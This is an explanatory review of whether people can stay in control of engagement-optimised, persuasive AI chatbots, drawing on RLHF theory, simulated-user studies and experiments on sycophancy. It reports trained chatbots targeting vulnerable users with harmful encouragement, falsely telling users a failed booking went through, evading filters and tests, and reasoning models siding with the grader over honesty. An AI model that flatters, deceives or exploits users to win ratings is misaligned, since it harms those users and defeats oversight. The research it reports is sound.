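# Whether people can remain in control of addictive and persuasive AI chatbots

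## What control, addiction and persuasion mean for chatbots

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, composing its replies as it goes. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and Google's Gemini each have around a billion users. People ask them for recipes, computer code, explanations of a diagnosis and advice about their marriages, and some people talk to them mainly for company. Companies tune some of these programs to please their users or to keep them talking, and experiments have found that talking to a chatbot can change a person's beliefs. Whether people can remain in control of such systems depends on how conversations affect the user and on what everyone else can see and do about it.

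Individual control is a person's ability to use a chatbot as much as they would choose on reflection, and to form beliefs and decisions by their own judgement. Someone who plans to chat for ten minutes before bed but keeps staying up until two, and regrets it each time, has lost some control over their use. Someone who gradually becomes convinced that their sister is malicious, because a chatbot always takes their side in a quarrel with her, has lost some control over their beliefs and may never notice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a large research review, divides personal autonomy in a similar way into authenticity, which means having values and motives that are one's own, and agency, the freedom and ability to act on them. Both rest on competence, which includes the ability to regulate oneself.

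Collective control is the ability of companies, regulators and the public to notice what a deployed system does to people and to change or withdraw it. Suppose a company releases an update that makes its chatbot agree with users a little more readily. Ratings go up. Some users start to avoid friends who argue with them, but they like the product and do not complain, and nobody outside the company can read the conversations. By the time a researcher works out what has happened, the new version has millions of devoted users who would protest if it were removed.

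One kind of control can fail while the other holds. For example, a state may have full legal power over slot machines that many gamblers cannot walk away from. Some researchers argue that persuasive AI could erode collective control directly, by weakening the judgement of the people who are supposed to oversee the AI.

### Habit, dependence and addiction

A habit is a behaviour that a cue sets off without much thought, as when a commuter sits down on the train and opens the app. Most habits are harmless, and people can stop them when they decide to. Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other sources of help and company. Psychologists also use the narrower term emotional dependence, which Bengio and colleagues describe as intense need and craving, unhealthy submission, and patterns such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings.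 In company data, only a small share of users show signs of emotional dependence, but a small share of a billion users is still many people.

Addiction is the stronger, clinical term for compulsive use that continues despite harm. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual includes gaming disorder, defined by impaired control over playing, growing priority for games over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, normally for at least a year. The main American psychiatric manual recognises gambling disorder. Neither manual lists a disorder of chatbot use, and it is disputed whether any chatbot use meets the clinical standard. The hours a person spends with a chatbot are not enough to show whether they are addicted. A programmer may use one all working day and forget about it at the weekend, while a lonely person who talks to one for half an hour each night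 may be unable to skip an evening.

Addiction research also distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the pull towards it. The two usually go together, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that one can occur without the other. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still made the facial movements that go with pleasure when they tasted sugar, but they no longer made any effort to eat. According to Berridge and Robinson's theory, addiction increases wanting while liking stays the same or fades.

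The distinction between wanting and liking matters for how companies judge their products. Return visits are closer to a measure of wanting than of liking, while a thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking at that moment. Neither measures whether the user is glad a month later to have spent the time.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. To measure it, researchers have one group talk with a chatbot that argues for a position, and give a control group an unrelated conversation or none. They then ask everyone how much they agree with the position on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average is 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the persuasive effect is eight points. This measures how much people's views changed but not how the chatbot changed them, so it can't distinguish manipulation from other kinds of persuasion.

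*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard scheme in which influence can take the form of coercion (threats or incentives that nobody could resist), exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances) or persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade the person's decision-making. Manipulation includes deception, which plants false beliefs, but it can also work without any false statement, for example by playing on someone's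 guilt.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also defines manipulation by its process, as a harmful subset of persuasion that subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Under this definition, a bad result does not prove that manipulation occurred. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who is given good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to it.

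The distinction is hard to apply in practice because most real persuasion mixes the two. In another of their examples, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, even in simple cases. One proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence, but several of the tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* are in plain view, such as nagging someone continually or making it clear that you will sulk if they choose otherwise. Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, but a politician without any faith can quote scripture so that religious voters take him for one of their own, and those voters are reasoning competently from what he has let them see. An arguer can also mislead with only true statements by leaving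 out the facts on the other side.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* treats such counterexamples as crippling for both proposals. It then argues that the most influential account also fails. On that account, manipulation is trickery, meaning an attempt to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) calls distinguishing manipulation from other forms of power "both important and difficult".

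Many definitions of manipulation require a manipulator who intends the influence, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether a system's output can count as manipulation when no human intends it. For example, a chatbot may flatter users because the people who rated its answers during training preferred flattery. No engineer wanted to mislead the user, and it is unclear whether the program wants anything. The definition that El-Sayed and colleagues give for AI output avoids this problem because it depends on how the output is likely to work on the person. For chatbots, it seems more useful to define manipulation this way, as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, whether or not anyone intends it.

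### How a company makes a chatbot

Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. They then train a model, which is a large network of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in that text. An algorithm changes the numbers slightly whenever a prediction is off. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully. Developers usually address this by training it further on examples of good answers.

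The next stage of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which gives any answer a score, *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and at two points about 88%. The chatbot then writes many answers, the preference model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

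The preference model learns which answers raters like. It does not directly measure whether an answer is true or what happens to a person who follows it. If raters tend to like agreement, training can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than is warranted. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check, so flattery does not increase the reward. No such check exists for personal advice, such as how to handle a quarrel with a sister.

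To turn a trained model into a product, the company adds standing instructions, a chat window, filters, and often a memory of past conversations. It can then test versions on live users by randomly assigning people to one or another and comparing the ratings, the length of conversations or the number of people who return the following week. Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a system to raise such measures of use. Selection can be enough without any training. If a company compares two versions ten times in a row and always picks the one that better keeps people coming back, it will end up with a chatbot that does this well, even if none of its engineers set out to build one.

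### Assistants, companions and revenue

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are designed to help with tasks. Companion apps offer a character, often a friend or romantic partner, and some have tens of millions of users. Their designers rely more on relationship-seeking, which is chatbot behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. However, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with general-purpose assistants while getting work done.

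How a company earns its money affects what it has reason to optimise. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however many messages a customer sends, and the company pays for the computing power behind each one, so it has no direct reason to prolong conversations. It does have a reason to make cancelling feel like a loss, which on a companion app may mean losing a friend. Advertising brings in more money when people see more advertisements, so it gives a company a direct reason to keep them chatting. A start-up with little revenue may also try to increase the time users spend on its app, because investors see this as a sign of future income.

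Large companies combine these sources of revenue. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, or roughly one user in eighteen. Business customers supplied over 40% of its revenue, and an advertising trial had reached an annual revenue rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks. Google's mix is less clear. In its October results, its parent company, Alphabet, published no figures for the Gemini app's revenue, paying subscribers or daily use, and did not mention advertising in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

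The number of users has kept growing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Rijo reports that Gemini passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a monthly count includes people who opened the app once, and adding them together would count many people twice. Neither figure measures how much time people spend using the chatbots. Even a low rate of harm matters at this scale, since a harm that reached one user in a thousand would reach 1.2 million of OpenAI's weekly users.

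### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as a flattering chatbot or a neutral one. The groups should then differ on average only in the chatbot they were given, so a later difference that is too large to be luck is an effect of the chatbot. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead pay randomly chosen users to stop using a technology and measure what changes.

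Most trials are short, and volunteers following a study's schedule may not behave like people using a chatbot alone at night. Average results can also hide a badly affected minority. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, we should expect only one case in a trial with a thousand people in the chatbot group.

Not every finding from a randomised trial is causal. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Experimenters can randomly assign how much effort a correction takes, but not the attitudes people bring with them. The second result is therefore a correlation, and people who like AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

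An observational study records what people do without assigning them to different conditions. It can cover far more people over far longer than an experiment, and it suits questions about how common something is, but it is weaker at showing cause. Several studies have found that heavy users of companion apps are lonelier. This could be because the apps make people lonely, because lonely people seek out the apps, or because something else, such as a bereavement, leads to both. Following the same people over time helps a little, by showing which change came first. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians working without AI help detected about 6% fewer tumours three months after AI was introduced than they had before, though other things may also have changed in those months.

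Conversation logs are also observational evidence. They record exactly what the chatbot wrote, and researchers can rate them for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The logs usually don't include what the user did after closing the app.

A case report describes one person in detail, such as someone who became delusional during months of conversation with a chatbot. It can establish that something happened, and the messages may suggest how. It can't show how often this happens, and it rarely shows the cause, because among more than a billion users, many would have had a breakdown in any given month without a chatbot. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, and noted that systematic studies were lacking. Companies are in the best position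 to do these studies because they already run randomised tests on live users, with groups far larger than any university could recruit, but outside researchers have little access to the data.

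## Theory and simulation: why training on approval can teach a chatbot to please and hold its users

Researchers who study how training on approval shapes a chatbot lack access to companies' live users, so they rely largely on mathematics and simulated users. Their work starts from an argument about incentives.

### The incentive argument

If a company trains its chatbot to get thumbs-up ratings, an answer can get one by helping the user, but also by making a bad decision feel like a good one or by concealing a mistake. The training algorithm receives only the rating, so it reinforces all three in the same way. A system rewarded for a signal that users produce can therefore increase its reward by influencing the users.

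People usually rate an answer soon after reading it. If a chatbot encourages someone to break off contact with their sister, they may feel supported that evening and regret it six months later, when it is too late to affect the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that users can't see everything a chatbot does. Companies do train on signals like these. The companion-app company Chai, for example, has trained on live engagement. Users of one deployed assistant gave above-average ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them.

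Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback increases agreement with false beliefs. Their idealised model of training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's score from the preference model, and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose that before this training, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, training raises the rate of agreement to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2.

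Whether training makes the chatbot agree more or less depends on the scores. If corrections always scored higher, the same formula would make it agree less. A higher average score for corrections would not guarantee this, because under strong training a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh it. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that scores often favoured agreement and that this predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour moved.

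### Why a vulnerable minority can be enough

Even if most people dislike harmful flattery, their ratings may not protect those who like it. Suppose that everyone rates an honest answer 0.80, while 98% of users rate a flattering, harmful answer 0.60 and the other 2% rate it 0.95. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 0.800, and one that flatters everyone averages 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.607. One that flatters only the 2% averages 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.803, the highest of the three.

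The company would see its average rating rise by 0.003 and might take this for a small improvement, although every vulnerable user now gets harmful answers. The chatbot does not need to identify these users very accurately. If a share q of the people it flatters are vulnerable, the average rating from everyone it flatters is 0.60 + 0.35q, which is higher than 0.80 when q is above about 57%.

This shows that targeting vulnerable users would earn the chatbot more reward, but not that the chatbot would learn to do it in training. To learn it, the chatbot must have some cue to who is vulnerable and must sometimes give the harmful answer, so that the algorithm can reinforce that answer.

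### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce this strategy. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked with users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and repeated the process with the new version until ratings stopped rising.

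The researchers ran this loop in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even advised them on how to do it. In the booking setting, the tool for buying tickets failed without users seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In the third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and the chatbot began to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked political questions, and the chatbot came to agree strongly with even their most extreme views.

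At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran that setting with a majority of users who preferred good advice and as few as 2% who were vulnerable. Even at 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the notes did not call them gullible.

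The researchers then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking in ways the filter often missed, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

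Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the therapy chatbot's scores but didn't fix its behaviour. A company that relied on such tests could unknowingly release a chatbot like this, which would be a failure of collective control.

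All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit such people if they exist and show some detectable sign, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues call the action-advice setting unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so the results provide little evidence about relationships that last for months.

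### Later simulations

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with eleven small and medium-sized models. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the action-advice and political settings, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). In the action-advice setting, telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm.

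The harm also depended on earlier training. Two medium-sized models without safety training exploited vulnerable users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained models of the same size did so very little. Chatbots could also get high ratings without harming users, since replies that asked the user a question tended to score better in both advice settings.

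Different training methods may partly explain why the results differ from those of the earlier study. Williams and colleagues drew 160 conversations in each round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful reply could greatly influence training if a user strongly approved of it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, which mainly strengthens what a chatbot already tends to do. Their results suggest that approval training does not always produce manipulation, but they too used simulated users, and their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

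In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a rival's. The audiences came to prefer the trained models' text, usually by a few percentage points, but harmful behaviour also became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, so winning an audience does not always require more deception. El and Zou also showed one model's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but not that deception was the reason.

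### Siding with the grader

In these simulations, a chatbot could have picked up harmful habits without representing the rating process. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training can also make a model act on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

They took two copies of the same model and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model's behaviour follows whatever it believes the grader rewards, the two copies should act differently.

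The models were successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a wider set of coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

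Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to coding, where success is easy to score and developers train models heavily. A model may behave differently in ordinary conversation. If the tendency carried over, a chatbot trained on a preference model would give the answer it expected to score well, even when it could tell the user needed a different one. It might also do well on safety tests for the same reason, which would make it harder to oversee.

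### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It is natural to assume that flattery only fools people who reason badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, challenge this with a model of a user who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which is true in the model, or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

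1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one chooses, or invents, whatever best supports what she just said.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The feedback loop is easiest to see with a chatbot that never lies but always picks the most agreeable fact. In the simulations, the chatbot chooses between two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot therefore reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. If the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, the sycophantic chatbot reports a misleading fact whenever it has at least one, which is 64% of the time. If she has said that they are safe, it reports one only when both facts are misleading,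 which is 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so often enough that most of the facts she hears are misleading, and her confidence tends to keep growing. If she starts at 50%, three misleading facts in a row raise her confidence to 77%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply and free to invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduced the risk but did not remove it.

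However, this user handles evidence ideally but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. This second user was misled much less often, though a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Cherry-picked truths misled her more than made-up claims, probably because she found cherry-picking harder to detect.

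If this second user starts undecided and models the chatbot correctly, probability theory implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from trusting a sycophantic chatbot as if it were impartial. Users in the model also can't consult friends, newspapers or a doctor, so the results apply best to people who discuss a subject only with a chatbot.

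### From individual to collective loss

Some researchers argue that losses of individual control could add up to a loss of collective control. Part of this argument is about whom people turn to for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes emotional support from chatbots as path-dependent, meaning that early choices make later choices in the same direction more likely. For example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets a kind reply. The next time they are upset, they are a little more likely to open the chatbot, which is always available, and a little less likely to call a friend.

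Their main evidence is a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. This supports the idea that experience shifts preferences, but participants reported their preferences, not their behavior. The study also doesn't show that the shift is hard to reverse, which path dependence in the stronger sense would require. In some trials lasting weeks, the appeal of chatbots declined, which would make lock-in less likely. But if people do confide less in friends and family, fewer of them will be able to notice when a chatbot is doing harm.

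Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that an AI system can generate many candidate replies, choose the most persuasive one and continue for as long as the person is willing to talk. If such systems held most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives favour. For example, people might come to believe things that make them more predictable or profitable customers.

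This conclusion depends on how persuasive the systems are, and Burtell and Woodside also give reasons to doubt that chatbots will be very persuasive. They note that a chatbot has no body language or first-hand experience, that people may distrust it, and that the pressure to conform may be weaker in a private conversation with a machine. Even a very persuasive chatbot would not make people's beliefs more alike if it simply agreed with each user. Sycophancy might leave their beliefs further apart, which would make it harder for them to agree that there is a problem and so weaken collective control in a different way.

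Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work and participation, people lose influence, and AI systems may also be more effective at pursuing incentives that were already bad for people. Problems in one of these areas then spread to the others. For instance, a company that profits from AI can use the money to influence policy and public opinion.

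Their discussion of culture bears most directly on chatbots. In the past, a practice that badly damaged the community that followed it tended to disappear with that community. Societies have also slowly developed what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies" to things like spam and online radicalisation. But AI could test huge numbers of messages or companion personalities and find those that best exploit human biases faster than people can learn to resist them.

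Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice harm, argue about it and organise against it, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues reply to a similar worry that the same pressures would weaken people's ability to coordinate. This claim, which they support mainly with argument and historical analogy, is the least tested step between one person's loss of control and everyone's. The strength of opposition probably depends heavily on how visible the harm is. A death that leads to a lawsuit can provoke opposition, but a chatbot that harms 2% of its users and pleases the rest may not.

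### Forces that pull the other way

Companies also have reasons to avoid building chatbots like this, including their reputation. A customer who arrives at the airport without a ticket will complain, and Shapira and colleagues cite research in which people put less trust in systems that rarely challenge their mistakes. But harm damages a company's reputation only if people can trace it back to the product. Burtell and Woodside note that companies have an economic incentive to avoid obvious falsehoods, but not necessarily to avoid persuasion or falsehoods that users are unlikely to catch.

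Subscriptions also help, because customers can cancel after a month they regret, so a renewal reflects a longer experience than a thumbs-up does. But renewals are still a signal that users produce, and attachment can raise them just as satisfaction can.

Developers can also write rules for the chatbot's behaviour and train it to follow them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions are a better basis for training than preferences. It argues that collecting more ratings will not remove sycophancy, because choosing between two answers can't fully express what a rater values and agreement is easily mistaken for quality. Shapira and colleagues are less pessimistic about ratings and propose lowering the scores of agreeing answers just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. To do this, developers would need a way to tell when a chatbot is agreeing with something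 false.

The simulations give rules some support. Safety training protected users in the therapy setting of Eshuijs and colleagues, but when Williams and colleagues gave their filter a written set of principles, it did not clearly outperform their other filters. Rules are easiest to enforce when a single reply can break them. A developer can check whether a chatbot has claimed that a failed booking went through, but it is much harder to write a rule or test that catches a chatbot being slightly too agreeable to the same person every evening for a year.

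## Experiments on flattery in a single conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much commercial chatbots flatter and how real people respond to a flattering chatbot, neither of which can be learned from simulated users. It examines social sycophancy, the researchers' term for affirming the user's actions, views or self-image, whether or not the chatbot agrees with any particular statement. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them by contradicting them.

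### An audit of eleven models

Cheng and colleagues sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They then used another AI model to judge whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

| Messages | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
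| Forum posts by people whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

Models reportedly affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, though this figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On the general requests, the models' approval rate was 48 points above the human rate, or more than twice as high.

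The human answers to these requests came from earlier studies of advice. Ten professional columnists wrote 39 of the answers, and the rest were top-rated comments on Reddit, a large discussion site. The comparison is therefore with the advice Reddit users liked best, which may be blunter than what most people would say to someone's face.

The approval rates also leave out most replies, because most took no clear side. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title gives the full counts for the general requests. Across all replies, the models openly approved in about 25% and openly disapproved in 3%, while people approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The gap therefore came at least as much from the models disapproving less often as from their approving more often.

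The forum posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was in the wrong. The human approval rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where readers had decided against the poster. The models had to pick one of two verdicts, so a model that answered at random would have sided with the poster half the time. An average of 51% could come from flattery, but also from poor judgement or different standards. Distinguishing these explanations would also require knowing how often the models decided against posters whom readers had supported. The general requests provide better evidence, because people could answer those either way.

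Approval rates also varied widely between models. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that approval on the forum posts ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, a Chinese model. But in the preprint, Qwen had the lowest approval rate for harmful acts, at 22%, so a ranking based on one kind of message may not hold for another. The researchers ran the audit between March and August 2025, and companies have since released newer models. The audit shows that the tendency was common across the industry at that time, but not how strong it is now.

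### Quarrels, imagined and real

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. In one quarrel, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, although his brother's wife, who is in the house, had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Participants read a reply telling them that they either were or were not in the wrong, and then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel.

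In the third experiment, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. They chose minor, ambiguous conflicts, such as not inviting a sibling to a party.

Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score combined three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got the flattering version and those who got the critical one.

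| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already knew the other person and had partly made up their minds. The live chat is the closest of the three to ordinary use, so its figures are probably the best guide. One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering chatbot suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical one did.

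Participants rated the flattering versions' replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted those versions 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use them again for similar questions. In written comments on the live chat, 7% of people with the flattering chatbot called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said this of the critical chatbot. These results support the incentive argument with real people, because a company choosing by ratings collected at the end of these conversations would have selected the flattering version.

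These experiments compare approval with condemnation but include no group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to no chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to flattery. If people's willingness to repair a quarrel would have averaged 5 without any chatbot, a half-point gap between the two groups could mean that flattery lowered it to 4.5 or that criticism raised it to 5.5. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to design because readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

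### A neutral tone and an AI label

The first experiment tested whether flattery has less effect when it doesn't sound friendly, by giving each verdict in two styles, one warm and chatty and the other neutral and machine-like. Even in the neutral style, people who read the flattering verdict felt 2.07 points more in the right and were 1.34 points less willing to repair the quarrel. The warm style changed the effect on feeling right by only 0.07 points, and the margin of error rules out a change much larger than half a point.

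In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. Those who were told it was a person trusted the writer more and rated the reply more highly, but the label made no significant difference to how much flattery swayed them.

This is evidence against relying on simple disclosure, though chatbot users normally know they are talking to a machine, so they would learn nothing new from the label. A warning that the chatbot tends to take the user's side would give them more information, but Cheng and colleagues did not test one. They found that flattery had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. However, they measured this perception rather than assigning it, so it may not be what caused the larger effect.

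### Forum verdicts and stated intentions

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which *Science* published in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the human baseline, objecting that highly rated comments may not reflect real social interactions, in which people are also likely to flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

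Cheng and colleagues reply to the letter that the right baseline depends on the role a chatbot plays, and that users expect it to be an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider at different times. They chose judgements by people with no stake in the quarrel because users often see chatbots as neutral. The audit's findings also held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead. They say it remains an open question whether friends would flatter more or less than chatbots.

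Strangers seem a fair comparison for someone who wants an outside opinion, but they are a poor guide to what a good friend would say, since a friend knows the history and may have reasons to be gentle. The forum's readers also hear only one side, and their verdicts reflect the norms of one mostly anonymous community. These limits affect whether the result counts as harm, though not the random assignment in the experiments. In the live chat, nobody had judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the critical chatbot would have pushed them towards apologising anyway.

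People may not do what they say they will. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. In the live chat, willingness to repair fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), so the effect on actual apologies may well be small. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, which are slightly closer to real behaviour, although nobody sent them. In these messages, 75% of people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

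### Political opinions and self-image

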